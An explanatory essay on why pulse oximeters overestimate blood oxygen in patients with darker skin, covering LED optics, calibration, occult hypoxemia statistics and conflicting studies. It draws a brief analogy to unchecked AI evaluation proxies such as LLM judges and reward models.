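# Pulse oximeter error in darker skin as a precedent for AI evaluation proxies that are rarely checked

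## The two ways of measuring blood oxygen, and what an evaluation proxy is

The pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, and hospitals everywhere trust it. In 2020, a comparison with blood samples showed that it missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Routine care had relied on the device since the 1980s without revealing this difference.

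Hospitals can measure blood oxygen in two ways, and for most patients they use only the less accurate one. This is sensible, but it is also how an error this large could go unnoticed.

### Blood and light

Hemoglobin, the protein that makes red blood cells red, carries 97 to 98% of the oxygen in blood. Arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) is the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen, and in a healthy adult it is usually in the high nineties. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls SaO2 the gold standard for blood oxygen saturation. It is not a complete measure of oxygen supply, because someone with severe anemia can have an SaO2 of 98% and still have too little hemoglobin to carry enough oxygen.

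Measuring arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) requires an arterial blood gas test, in which a clinician draws blood from an artery with a needle and puts the sample through an analyser. A co-oximeter in the analyser passes light of several wavelengths through the blood itself to measure how much of the hemoglobin is carrying oxygen and how much is in some other state. Some analysers instead calculate SaO2 from other properties of the sample, so not every SaO2 in a hospital record comes from a co-oximeter. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, used records from American veterans' hospitals. They excluded values labelled "calculated" but had no information on whether the rest came from a co-oximeter.

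The main drawback of an arterial blood test is the needle. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* that an arterial puncture is invasive and often hurts more than an ordinary blood test. The result also describes only the moment of the draw, so it can be normal even if the patient's oxygen falls ten minutes later. In intensive care, a catheter left in the artery allows repeated samples without repeated punctures, which is one reason so much of the evidence on oximeters comes from very sick people.

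A pulse oximeter needs no blood sample, is painless and updates continuously. It sends red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger, compares how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs, and looks up the ratio on a curve that engineers derived from experiments. The number on the display is SpO2, the oximeter's estimate of SaO2. Because the device infers oxygen saturation from light, its estimate can be badly wrong. *Pulse Oximetry*, a 2026 review, gives the example of carbon monoxide poisoning. A two-wavelength oximeter cannot distinguish hemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide from hemoglobin that carries oxygen, so the display may look normal while the patient's life is in danger, and only co-oximetry can show the true saturation.

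Doctors know about carbon monoxide and order the blood test when they suspect it. For most other patients, they rely on the oximeter reading alone. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease in which low oxygen is an obvious worry. Only 1.1% of those patients had an arterial blood gas test.

### Why 92% and 88% matter

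An error of three or four points can do harm because treatment rules depend on differences of a single point. Valbuena and colleagues counted an SpO2 of 92% or above as reassuring because clinicians would probably not give more oxygen at that level. During the covid-19 pandemic, the English health service lent oximeters to people at home and told them to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, used those two thresholds in EXAKT, a test of five of the scheme's devices on 903 intensive-care patients.

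At the low end, most researchers count a patient as truly short of oxygen when saturation is below 88%. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, also uses 88% in deciding whether to pay for oxygen at home. Under CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD)* (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare), one way to qualify is a saturation at or below 88% at rest, breathing room air, measured by either a blood gas or an oximeter. A patient whose oximeter reads three points high can therefore fail to qualify solely because of the device's error.

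Medical societies disagree about which saturation to target, and neither line is fixed by physiology. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* surveys the guidelines and lists a British target of 94 to 98% for most patients, while several other bodies accept 90% or more. For patients at risk of hypercapnia, a build-up of carbon dioxide that extra oxygen can make worse, the usual target is 88 to 92%. Still, nearly all the decisions fall in a band about ten points wide. A patient with a true saturation of 87% and a reading of 93% is below both lines but appears to be above them, and the display gives no reason to check again.

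Clinicians call this state occult hypoxemia: SaO2 is low, usually below 88%, while SpO2 looks acceptable, usually 92% or more.

### Two ways to count a miss

Suppose that 1,000 patients have both measurements at the same moment. The counts below are invented, because hospital studies seldom publish all four cells.

| | SaO2 below 88% (truly low) | SaO2 88% or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpO2 below 92% (alarm) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
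| SpO2 92% or more (reassuring) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A "positive" here is a warning of low oxygen, so a false negative is a patient with low oxygen whom the oximeter doesn't flag, and a false positive is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with actually low oxygen whom the oximeter flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the other 20%. Specificity is the share of the remaining patients whom the oximeter doesn't flag, which is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the other 10%.

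Moving the alarm line lowers one error rate and raises the other. If the hospital raises the line from 92% to 94%, it catches more patients with low oxygen but also gives more false alarms for healthy ones. An oximeter that consistently reads high has the same effect as a lower alarm line, giving fewer false alarms but missing more patients with low oxygen. EXAKT found this pattern among its five devices and also across skin tones, where false negatives rose and false positives fell as skin got darker.

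The 20 patients in the lower left cell are the cases of occult hypoxemia. They make up 2.4% of the 830 patients with reassuring readings and 20% of the 100 patients whose oxygen was truly low. Both percentages are correct, but the literature calls both the rate of occult hypoxemia.

The first is the share of reassuring readings that are wrong (one minus the negative predictive value). A nurse needs to know this when the screen shows 94%. The second is the share of patients with truly low blood oxygen whom the oximeter misses (the false-negative rate). This is the better measure of how well the oximeter detects low oxygen.

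They can also change independently. Suppose the same oximeter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a sicker ward where 300 of 1,000 patients truly have low blood oxygen. It misses 60 of them and gives correct reassuring readings for 630 of the other 700. The false-negative rate is still 20%, but 60 of the 690 reassuring readings are now wrong, or 8.7%, more than three times the earlier figure.

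The 2020 finding at the head of this section is a threefold gap in the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. Taken alone, it could reflect a higher rate of low oxygen among the Black patients who had blood drawn, even if the device had no fault. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 studies, notes that comparing groups on this measure assumes that low oxygen is equally common in both. Only three of the 18 retrospective hospital studies in the review reported misses as a share of the cases where oxygen was truly low.

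EXAKT largely answers the objection. It measured the false-negative rate among cases with an SaO2 of 92% or below, and found that the rate rose with darker skin for all five oximeters. This rate is unaffected by how many patients have low saturation, but it still varies with how low their saturation is, since an oximeter will catch a saturation of 75% more easily than one just under 92%. EXAKT's statistical models therefore adjusted for SaO2 to compare patients with light and dark skin at the same true saturation.

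Published figures also vary because studies define and count occult hypoxemia differently. The 2024 review by Martin and colleagues found at least five definitions, and some studies divided by all readings rather than only the reassuring ones. Some counted patients, while others counted readings, including several from the same person. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled fifteen studies and found occult hypoxemia 1.67 times as common in Black as in White patients when they counted patients, and 2.31 times as common when they counted paired readings. So "about three times" is at the high end, though all three figures show occult hypoxemia is more common in Black patients.

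### Proxies, ground truth and subgroups

An oximeter reading is a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a harder one. An evaluation proxy is one that people use to judge how good something is, in place of the measurement they care about. Ground truth is the trusted reference for checking the proxy, which for the oximeter is SaO2 from a co-oximeter.

A measurement that one project treats as a proxy can be the trusted reference in another. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a machine-learning system that predicts blood oxygen from a person's breathing, with pulse oximeter readings as the reference. The paper reports that these readings run higher in its Black subjects, while the system's predictions look more similar across the two races, and it interprets this as a sign that the system corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias. That may be right,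 but predictions can be similar for two groups and inaccurate for both, so settling the question would require arterial blood measurements.

A subgroup is a set of cases, such as patients with dark skin or answers written in one dialect, for which a proxy's error may differ from the average. Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that if a proxy only adds random noise, a model trained on enough data learns about what it would have learned from the correct measurements. More data of the same kind does not help, however, if the proxy errs differently for different groups.

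They also warn that aggregate measures can hide poor performance in a subgroup. If a proxy misses 10% of the bad cases in a group that accounts for 90% of them, and 30% in the group that accounts for the rest, its overall false-negative rate is 12%. Someone who sees only the overall rate has no reason to suspect that the rate in the second group is 30%.

Real oximeter data show the same thing. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports acceptable average agreement between SpO2 and SaO2 in OpenOximetry, a shared collection of paired measurements. Yet the oximeter read 90% or more while true saturation was below 90% in 6.6% of observations from people with light skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 18.9% with dark skin. Papers on data science and machine learning already use oximetry as an example of measurement error that differs by group. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in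 Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) adds that such bedside errors enter the health datasets used in later research.

AI developers have a similar measurement problem. They want to know whether a system's answers are correct, safe or useful, and the obvious way to find out is to have competent people read them. That is slow and expensive for millions of answers, so developers use two kinds of stand-in. An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) that grades the outputs of AI systems. Given a question and grading instructions, it either scores one answer or picks the better of two. A reward model is trained to predict human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model until the answer they preferred tends to get the higher score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have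 scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then use the scores to train or rank other models.

Human labels are the ground truth for both LLM judges and reward models. A developer can build an LLM judge without collecting new human grades, then check it by having people grade a sample of the same answers and measuring how often they agree with the judge. A reward model is trained on human labels, and the usual test is whether it predicts human comparisons that the developer held back from training. In either case, people see a small part of what the proxy goes on to score. The table's terms also apply here if "truly low" becomes "truly bad". A false negative is then a bad answer that the judge passes, and the two denominators are the answers it passed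 and the answers that were bad.

The comparison with oximeters still has to be tested. Showing that AI evaluation has the same problem would require evidence that judges and reward models err more for some subgroups, and separate evidence that developers' usual checks would not reveal the difference.

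## How melanin raises a pulse oximeter's reading

Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, can raise a pulse oximeter's reading, although in principle it shouldn't. The oximeter takes its reading from what pulses with the heartbeat, and melanin doesn't pulse because it is in the outer layer of the skin, not in the blood. The leading explanation for the error is that the oximeter's arithmetic fully cancels melanin only if each light has a single wavelength, and the lights in ordinary oximeters emit a band of wavelengths.

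### From two lights to one number

A finger clip shines red and infrared light from light-emitting diodes (LEDs) through the fingertip, and a sensor on the far side measures how much of each arrives. Some devices put the sensor beside the LEDs instead and measure the light that comes back.

Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than oxygenated hemoglobin, about eleven times as much according to the figures used in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024). Oxygenated hemoglobin absorbs somewhat more infrared light. As oxygen falls, arterial blood therefore absorbs more red light and a little less infrared.

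Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb light, but by an almost constant amount. With each heartbeat the arteries swell, and the light at the sensor dips slightly. The signal at each wavelength thus has a large steady part, which engineers call DC, and a small pulsing part, which they call AC. The oximeter divides the pulsing part by the steady part for each color, then divides the red result by the infrared result:

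R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_IR / DC_IR)

R is known as the ratio of ratios. A calibration line turns it into the number on the display:

SpO2 = C1 − C2 · R

C1 and C2 are constants, and the minus sign means that a lower R gives a higher reading. Al-Halawani and colleagues give 110 and 25 as the constants for a widely used commercial calibration line. With these constants, an R of 0.88 gives a reading of 88%, and an R of 0.72 gives 92%. Underestimating R by 0.16 is therefore enough to make the oxygen level of a patient at the edge of hypoxemia look acceptable.

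Manufacturers find C1 and C2 by experiment, because red and infrared light scatter differently in tissue and simple theory doesn't give the right line. A healthy volunteer with a catheter in an artery breathes air with increasing amounts of nitrogen, which lowers their oxygen saturation in steps, often to about 70%. At each step, researchers record R and draw blood to measure SaO2. They then choose the constants that best fit the pairs of R and SaO2. Each manufacturer keeps its own curve private.

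### Why skin color should cancel

Suppose that melanin blocks half of the red light. The pulsing and steady parts of the red signal both halve, so their ratio stays the same. If melanin blocks a fifth of the infrared, the infrared ratio also stays the same. In symbols, melanin multiplies AC_red and DC_red by one factor, α, and AC_IR and DC_IR by another, β, and both factors cancel out of R. Melanin does absorb more red light than infrared, but that difference alone would not cause an error.

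*Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* (Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues, 2024) checked this by testing six makes and models of oximeter with filters made of synthetic melanin. The six included some that the English health service lent out during the pandemic. The darkest filters weakened red light far more than infrared, yet no device read too high. Two gave no reading behind the darkest filter.

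However, the set-up made that result likely. An electronic simulator imitated the pulse by varying the brightness of its own lights, so every wavelength in the red band pulsed by the same fraction, and a filter could change the mixture of wavelengths without changing R. In a finger, the blood produces the pulse and absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others, so the mixture can affect R. In EXAKT, Martin and colleagues found that, at the same SaO2, readings from real fingers averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin, depending on the device and the saturation.

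### Why it doesn't cancel

An oximeter's red LED emits a band of wavelengths that peaks at its nominal 660 nanometres. Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, put the width of the band in oximeter LEDs at roughly 20 to 50 nanometres at half of peak brightness, with tails that extend further. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the red light that gets through dark skin is dimmer and has a longer average wavelength. Rea and Bierman (2023), in *Light source spectra are the likely cause of systematic bias*, proposed this shift in wavelength as the source of the error.

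The shift matters because the absorption of oxygen-poor hemoglobin drops steeply across this part of the spectrum. The light that gets through the melanin is the light this hemoglobin absorbs least, so the red pulse shrinks relative to the steady red signal, R falls, and the reading rises.

Dividing by the steady signal corrects for the light lost to melanin, but not for the change melanin makes in the mix of wavelengths. In an invented example, a red LED emits equal amounts of two wavelengths. The shorter one pulses by 3% with each heartbeat and the longer one by 2%, so without melanin the combined red signal pulses by 2.5%. If the infrared signal also pulses by 2.5%, R is 1 and the commercial line above gives a reading of 85%. If melanin then lets through 10% of the shorter wavelength and 20% of the longer, the sensor receives twice as much of the longer wavelength as of the shorter, and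 the combined red signal pulses by only 2.33%. R falls to 0.93 and the reading rises to nearly 87%, although the blood hasn't changed.

The same example shows why the gap widens as oxygen falls. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs little red light, and absorbs it about equally across the band. In fully oxygenated blood, both red wavelengths would pulse by nearly the same fraction, so the mixture would hardly matter. As more hemoglobin loses its oxygen, the two fractions differ more and the shift causes a larger error. Melanin may also shift the infrared light, but both forms of hemoglobin absorb fairly evenly across that band, so R barely changes.

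In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with nail polish. They chose a polish that, like melanin, absorbs short wavelengths more than long ones, and found that it shifted the average wavelength of a red LED by about 7 nanometres. They then pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels. With the polish in the light path, an LED oximeter read too high, and the error grew as saturation fell. A laser oximeter, whose red light spans less than one nanometre, gave the same readings with and without the polish. This bench test used real blood to make the pulse, which is probably why it found an error that the tests with melanin filters did not.

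### The calibration sample decides who gets the error

When researchers fit a line to a group of volunteers, it suits, at best, the typical amount of melanin in that group. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, put the usual share of light-skinned volunteers at about 85%, which reflects the minimum share of dark-skinned volunteers that American approval rules require. At the same SaO2, someone with darker skin than most of the sample has a lower R, which the line converts into too high a reading.

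If most of the volunteers had dark skin, light-skinned patients would instead get readings that were too low, because their R would be higher than the calibration line was built for. They would then set off more false alarms. An even mixture would divide the error between the groups but would not remove the gap between their readings, which comes from the optics.

Pulse oximeters also have sources of error other than skin color. Martin and colleagues found that all five of their devices tended to read low at high saturations and high at low ones. Melanin's extra point could therefore make the reading more accurate when a dark-skinned patient has plenty of oxygen, but when the patient has too little, it adds to an existing overestimate, which is the dangerous direction of error.

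A manufacturer could instead store a different line for each skin tone. Al-Halawani and colleagues tried this on simulated fingers. Multiplying R by 1.23 aligned the values for moderately dark skin with those for light skin, but no single multiplier worked for dark skin across the whole range of saturations. Blaney and Fantini point out that the oximeter would also need a separate measurement of the patient's skin tone, and they would prefer a device that doesn't require one.

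### What pigs and simulated fingers add

The spectrum of an LED and the absorption curves of melanin and hemoglobin have been measured directly. It is harder to establish how far melanin shifts the light inside a living finger and how many points of error result. Bierman and colleagues investigated this in 2024 by measuring R in 31 people with both broad-band and single-wavelength light. According to Blaney and Fantini's summary, R depended on the type of light, more strongly in people with more melanin.

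Putcha and colleagues avoided the differences between one person and another by using Hampshire pigs, which each have both dark and light skin. Two sensors on the same pig can measure the same blood at the same moment through different amounts of pigment. The team lowered the oxygen saturation of two pigs from 100% to about 70% and took around ten arterial samples each time. They discarded four of the sixteen recordings because the sensors had adhered poorly, which left six pairs of recordings from dark and light skin.

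In dark skin, R changed less as oxygen fell because the red pulse responded less than it did in light skin. The infrared pulse responded about equally in both. A calibration line based on light skin would therefore give readings that are increasingly too high as blood oxygen falls, which is also the pattern in human patients.

This is good evidence that pigment itself changes the signal, since illness, race and the timing of the blood sample can't explain a difference between two patches on one pig. But six pairs from two animals are few, and they aren't independent. The sensors measured reflected light, unlike most finger clips. The LEDs were equally bright on both patches, so the signal from dark skin was poorer to begin with. Because the experiment used only LEDs, it can't show whether the spectral shift or some other effect of melanin flattened the response.

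Simulations can separate those effects, though their results depend on the model of the finger. Blaney and Fantini of Tufts University, who had not proposed the spectral explanation, represented the finger as a uniform slab of tissue with a melanin filter on each side. Melanin did not change the calibration curve with ideal lasers, but it did with LEDs that had a bandwidth of 50 nanometres. The error grew with more melanin, lower oxygen saturation and wider bands. Because 50 nanometres is at the top of the realistic range, the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

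Two other groups used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer follows millions of photons as they scatter at random through model tissue. Both treated each light as a single wavelength, which rules out a spectral shift, but still found an effect of skin color in some conditions.

Al-Halawani and colleagues modelled light passing through the finger. For true saturations of 86 to 92%, their model overestimated saturation by an average of 1.7 percentage points in light skin and 9.3 in dark skin. The corresponding averages they took from the 2020 hospital comparison were 0.5 and 3.3. They attribute the model's larger errors to its simplifications. Random error in the simulation may also contribute, because the infrared signal for dark skin fluctuates between saturation levels when it should change smoothly.

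Narayana Swamy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the bias*, found instead that skin color had no measurable effect on R when light passed through their model finger. But when the sensor was on the same side as the light, dark skin produced readings that were too high. At a saturation of 90%, darker skin removed 86% of the red pulse but only 81% of the steady red light, so the two losses no longer cancelled. The steady light lost less because some of it returned from shallow tissue without reaching an artery. Moving the sensor to 4.5 millimetres from the light made the photons travel deeper, and the difference disappeared.

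The models give conflicting results for the ordinary finger clip, and their assumptions may explain why. For example, Al-Halawani and colleagues assumed that blood in the veins pulses as much as blood in the arteries, and Blaney and Fantini suspect that this affected the result. They also suggest that the models may have captured separate effects that add together in a real finger.

Light scattering is one possible cause of such an effect. Melanin scatters light as well as absorbing it, and Narayana Swamy and colleagues suggested in their bench paper that the extra scattering could lengthen the path of red light and so disturb R. Their later simulation gives this idea little support. The typical path of red light through the finger was shorter in dark skin (1.47 centimetres against 1.65) because absorption removed the photons that would have travelled furthest.

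The bench test also revealed another possible cause: light that leaks from the LED to the sensor without passing through the finger. When the team removed the barrier that blocked this light, a Masimo oximeter read too high. A poorly fitting clip might let in enough stray light to do the same, although nobody has shown how often this happens with patients.

### Replacing the LEDs with lasers

If the error occurs because LEDs emit a range of wavelengths, a laser should remove it. Pologe and colleagues tested this on 18 healthy volunteers, nine with dark skin and nine with light skin, chosen from opposite ends of a ten-shade scale. Each volunteer wore two commercial LED oximeters and four copies of a laser prototype at the same time. The researchers lowered the volunteers' blood oxygen in steps and compared every reading with a measurement from arterial blood. The table gives the mean error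 in percentage points.

| Oximeter | Dark skin | Light skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | +3.07 | +2.27 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | +3.25 | +1.03 | 2.22 |
| Zynex prototype (laser) | +0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

The laser device had the smallest errors and the smallest gap between the groups. Four of the five authors worked for Zynex Monitoring Solutions, which owns the prototype, and they declare this conflict of interest. The paper's title says that lasers eliminate the effect of pigment, but a study of 18 people is too small to establish that.

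The comparison also involved more than a change of light source. The prototype had its own calibration, and its sensors sat on different fingers from the LED sensors. Both LED models read well over a point too high on average across dark and light skin combined, so pigment can't be the whole reason they did worse. The analysis included only readings with a perfusion index above 1%. This index is the size of the pulse as a percentage of the steady signal, and a low value usually means that little blood is reaching the finger. The results therefore don't show how lasers perform when blood flow is weak.

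Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength light sources would reduce occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. White patients would benefit because their skin also contains melanin, which adds both consistent and random error. The random error arises because melanin lies in uneven clumps, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much of it the light passes through.

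These percentages come from a model, and no trial has measured them. Benner and colleagues took the average errors that Parr and colleagues had pooled for Black and White patients, and paired them with melanin levels that other researchers had measured in other people. They drew a straight line through the two points and extended it to zero melanin. Two points can't show whether the relationship is linear. The method also assumes that a laser would perform as if the skin contained no melanin, so it ignores any effect of pigment that a laser wouldn't remove.

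### Weak blood flow to the finger

One such effect may involve circulation. Bickler and Tremper (2022) argued in an editorial that when little blood reaches the finger, melanin makes a weak signal weaker. Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues, including Bickler, tested the idea at the University of California, San Francisco. *Low perfusion and missed diagnosis of hypoxemia by pulse oximetry* reports their analysis of 9,763 pairs of blood samples and readings from two oximeters common in hospitals, taken from 146 healthy volunteers, 43 of them with dark skin.

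In a study of volunteers, some pulse oximeter readings of 92 to 96% were taken when blood flow was weak (a perfusion index below 1%). The true saturation was below 88% for 1.1% of these readings in light skin, 8.2% in medium skin and 21.1% in dark skin. With good blood flow, errors in dark and light skin were nearly comparable. The contrast between the groups is striking, but the percentages don't carry over to a hospital ward, because they are shares of reassuring readings and the researchers were lowering the volunteers' oxygen on purpose.

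Dark-skinned volunteers did not have weaker blood flow than the others, so the error came from the combination of dark skin and weak flow. When both were present, the share was 30.2% for the Masimo oximeter and 7.9% for the Nellcor.

The spectral shift alone doesn't predict this pattern. Weak flow shrinks the red and infrared pulses by about the same proportion, which leaves R unchanged, so a shift in wavelength should cause much the same error whether flow is strong or weak. Something else must affect the reading when the pulse is faint, most likely noise or the way a particular device processes a poor signal. *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms* reports that darker artificial fingers give a smaller pulse and a noisier signal. Dim light alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the filters in the bench tests dimmed the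 light severely without raising any reading. But those filters didn't reproduce the conditions in a cold hand, where the pulse becomes a smaller fraction of the light.

Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024), all Masimo employees, found no such problem in *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry*, which reanalysed 7,183 pairs from 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. At a perfusion index of 1% or less, the mean error was +0.19 points in Black volunteers and +0.91 in White volunteers, and no reading met the definition of occult hypoxemia. They object that the San Francisco team used discontinued models and placed the Masimo sensor on ears as well as fingers. They also credit the company's practice of calibrating on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people.

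Those are reasonable objections, and newer equipment may well be better. But only 624 of the pairs came from periods of weak flow. The most important cases, which combined weak flow with a saturation below 90%, made up just 178 pairs from 12 Black volunteers. The company's figures are also hard to reconcile with the laser trial, in which a Masimo oximeter read about three points too high in dark skin even with good flow. Each company's staff got the result that favoured its own product, and the sensors may have differed, so neither study is conclusive about how current LED oximeters perform.

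The San Francisco team's finding is more worrying for hospitals because weak blood flow to the fingers is common in patients with sepsis, diabetes or diseased arteries. But laboratories test oximeters on healthy volunteers and often warm their hands first.

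## How often low oxygen was missed in hospitals, and what followed

Researchers have mostly studied how oximeters perform on hospital patients by searching old medical records for oximeter readings taken at about the same time as arterial blood samples. The records leave little doubt that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, but they are much weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

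### The 2020 comparison

The comparison that drew wide attention in 2020 used two sets of records. The first covered adults receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, with 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients. The second covered intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, with 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients.

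The two measurements in each pair were at most ten minutes apart. To exclude calculated values of SaO2, the researchers kept only blood samples that also had results for carboxyhemoglobin and methemoglobin, two abnormal forms of hemoglobin that a co-oximeter measures. They then counted how often the blood's true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read between 92 and 96%.

| Records | Black patients | White patients |
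|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Occult hypoxemia was 3.3 times as common in Black patients as in White patients in the first set and 2.7 times as common in the second. The Michigan rates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and a score of circulatory failure (11.4% in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients). Excluding patients with diabetes or high carboxyhemoglobin also made little difference. The rates for Black patients are less precise than one would expect from the number of readings, because many readings came from the same people. In Michigan, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 16.0%.

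All four percentages are shares of reassuring readings, so they depend on how common low oxygen was in each group. The comparison also included the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on this. If one blood sample has an SaO2 below 88% and another has an SaO2 of 88% or above, the area is the chance that the oximeter reading paired with the first sample is the lower of the two. Guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan the area was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients.

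Adding two points to every reading would not change their order, so it would not change this score. The lower score therefore suggests that oximeters were also worse at telling low oxygen from adequate oxygen in Black patients, which a fixed correction could not repair. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the score also depends on how far below 88% the low samples were.

### A small average error and many missed cases

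Later studies found the same direction of error but usually a smaller gap. Parr and colleagues found pooled ratios below the 2020 figures. They also pooled the errors from 11 studies with about 456,000 paired readings. On average, oximeters read 1.16 points too high in Black patients and 0.44 too high in White patients.

The average errors differed by only 0.72 points, but individual errors varied widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points in Black patients and 3.80 in White patients. A patient whose SaO2 is just under 88% gets a reading of 92% only if the oximeter reads about four points high. If the errors followed a bell curve, 26% of readings in Black patients and 17% in White patients would be at least that much too high. A shift of less than a point, together with a slightly wider spread, can therefore produce about one and a half times as many large overestimates.

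The wide spread is also a reason for caution about any single patient's reading, whatever their skin color. Earlier, smaller studies found a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. Some of the extra spread in the newer data may come from the records rather than the oximeters, because a very sick patient's oxygen can change within ten minutes, so two measurements taken in that time can differ and both be right.

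Shi and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar view from the older evidence in *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*. They judged that the average error met international standards but that readings varied unacceptably, and that a small overestimate could be crucial for a patient near a treatment threshold.

### Why some studies found no effect

In the 2024 review by Martin and colleagues, 30 of 44 studies found that oximeters were more likely to read too high in people with darker skin. The results depended heavily on the type of study. Of the 18 studies that used existing hospital records, 17 found some inaccuracy linked to ethnicity, but nine of the 18 that recruited patients to compare oximeter readings with blood oxygen measurements found no inaccuracy linked to skin tone.

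Planned studies are normally better evidence than searches of old records, but this split counts less against the finding than it otherwise would. The planned studies were small, with 2,170 patients in all, and several of those that found nothing had little chance of detecting a difference. One recruited 100 critically ill patients with dark skin, most of whom had an SaO2 above 95%, where the error is smallest. Another tested 101 patients during exercise, only 5% of whom had moderately dark skin.

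A third study, of 295 emergency patients, found no difference in average error by skin tone, but the oximeter's signal was unstable in 32% of patients with dark skin and 11% of the others. An unstable signal is a nuisance, but the nurse can at least see that something is wrong.

Pilcher, Ploen and colleagues (2020) reported the largest of these studies in *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values*. They recruited 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, 85% of them outpatients, and recorded skin color on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). The oximeters read 1.2 percentage points too low on average, and every patient with an SaO2 below 90% had an oximeter reading below 92%.

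That is a good result for the mostly light-skinned patients in the study, but only one of the 400 had type V skin and none had type VI. Pilcher and colleagues wrote that they therefore could not evaluate the effect of dark skin, and they could compare only light skin with medium skin. The perfect detection of low oxygen also rests on just 35 patients. An oximeter that misses low oxygen in 5% of such patients would still detect it in all 35 about one time in six.

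The other large planned study did find an effect. In *A two centre observational study of simultaneous pulse oximetry* (2018), Ebmeier and colleagues tested Masimo and Philips oximeters on intensive-care patients in the same two countries. According to the review, the study included 394 patients, and readings relative to SaO2 were 2.4 points higher in dark skin than in light skin (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6).

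The study nevertheless concluded that oximeters had no significant average error and that most of the variables it examined had little or no effect. Both results can be true because only about 17% of the patients belonged to ethnic groups likely to have darker skin. Even if the oximeter read 2.4 points higher in all of them, the average for the whole study would rise by only 0.4 points.

Martin and colleagues' 2026 paper on EXAKT cites these two studies as conflicting evidence. The conflict is weaker than it looks, because the study of 400 patients included almost no patients in whom the error could have been found. EXAKT deliberately recruited more patients with dark skin, measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer (an instrument that records reflected light), and found more missed cases among patients with darker skin.

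### What recorded race leaves out

The optical explanation for the error concerns melanin, but hospital records usually contain only race or ethnicity. Studies of old records supplied about 99% of the participants in the 2024 review, and none of these studies measured skin tone. Across all 44 studies, researchers measured skin tone in 2,353 people, or 1.1% of participants. The review's abstract gives the number of studies that measured it as 11, but its text also gives 13 and 15.

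People who report the same race can have very different skin tones. In EXAKT's table, at least 177 patients were Black, but only 150 patients of any ethnicity fell into the "dark" skin category, so at least 27 Black patients had skin lighter than that category.

Racial groups include a mix of skin tones, so comparing patients by race usually understates the gap between dark and light skin. In an invented example, an oximeter gives a falsely reassuring reading to 12% of patients with dark skin and 4% of patients with light skin. If 70% of the patients recorded as Black and 5% of those recorded as White have dark skin, the rates by race are 9.6% and 4.4%, and a threefold difference by skin tone appears as a 2.2-fold difference by race. Martin and colleagues suggest in their review that studies based on ethnicity may have understated the oximeter's error for this reason.

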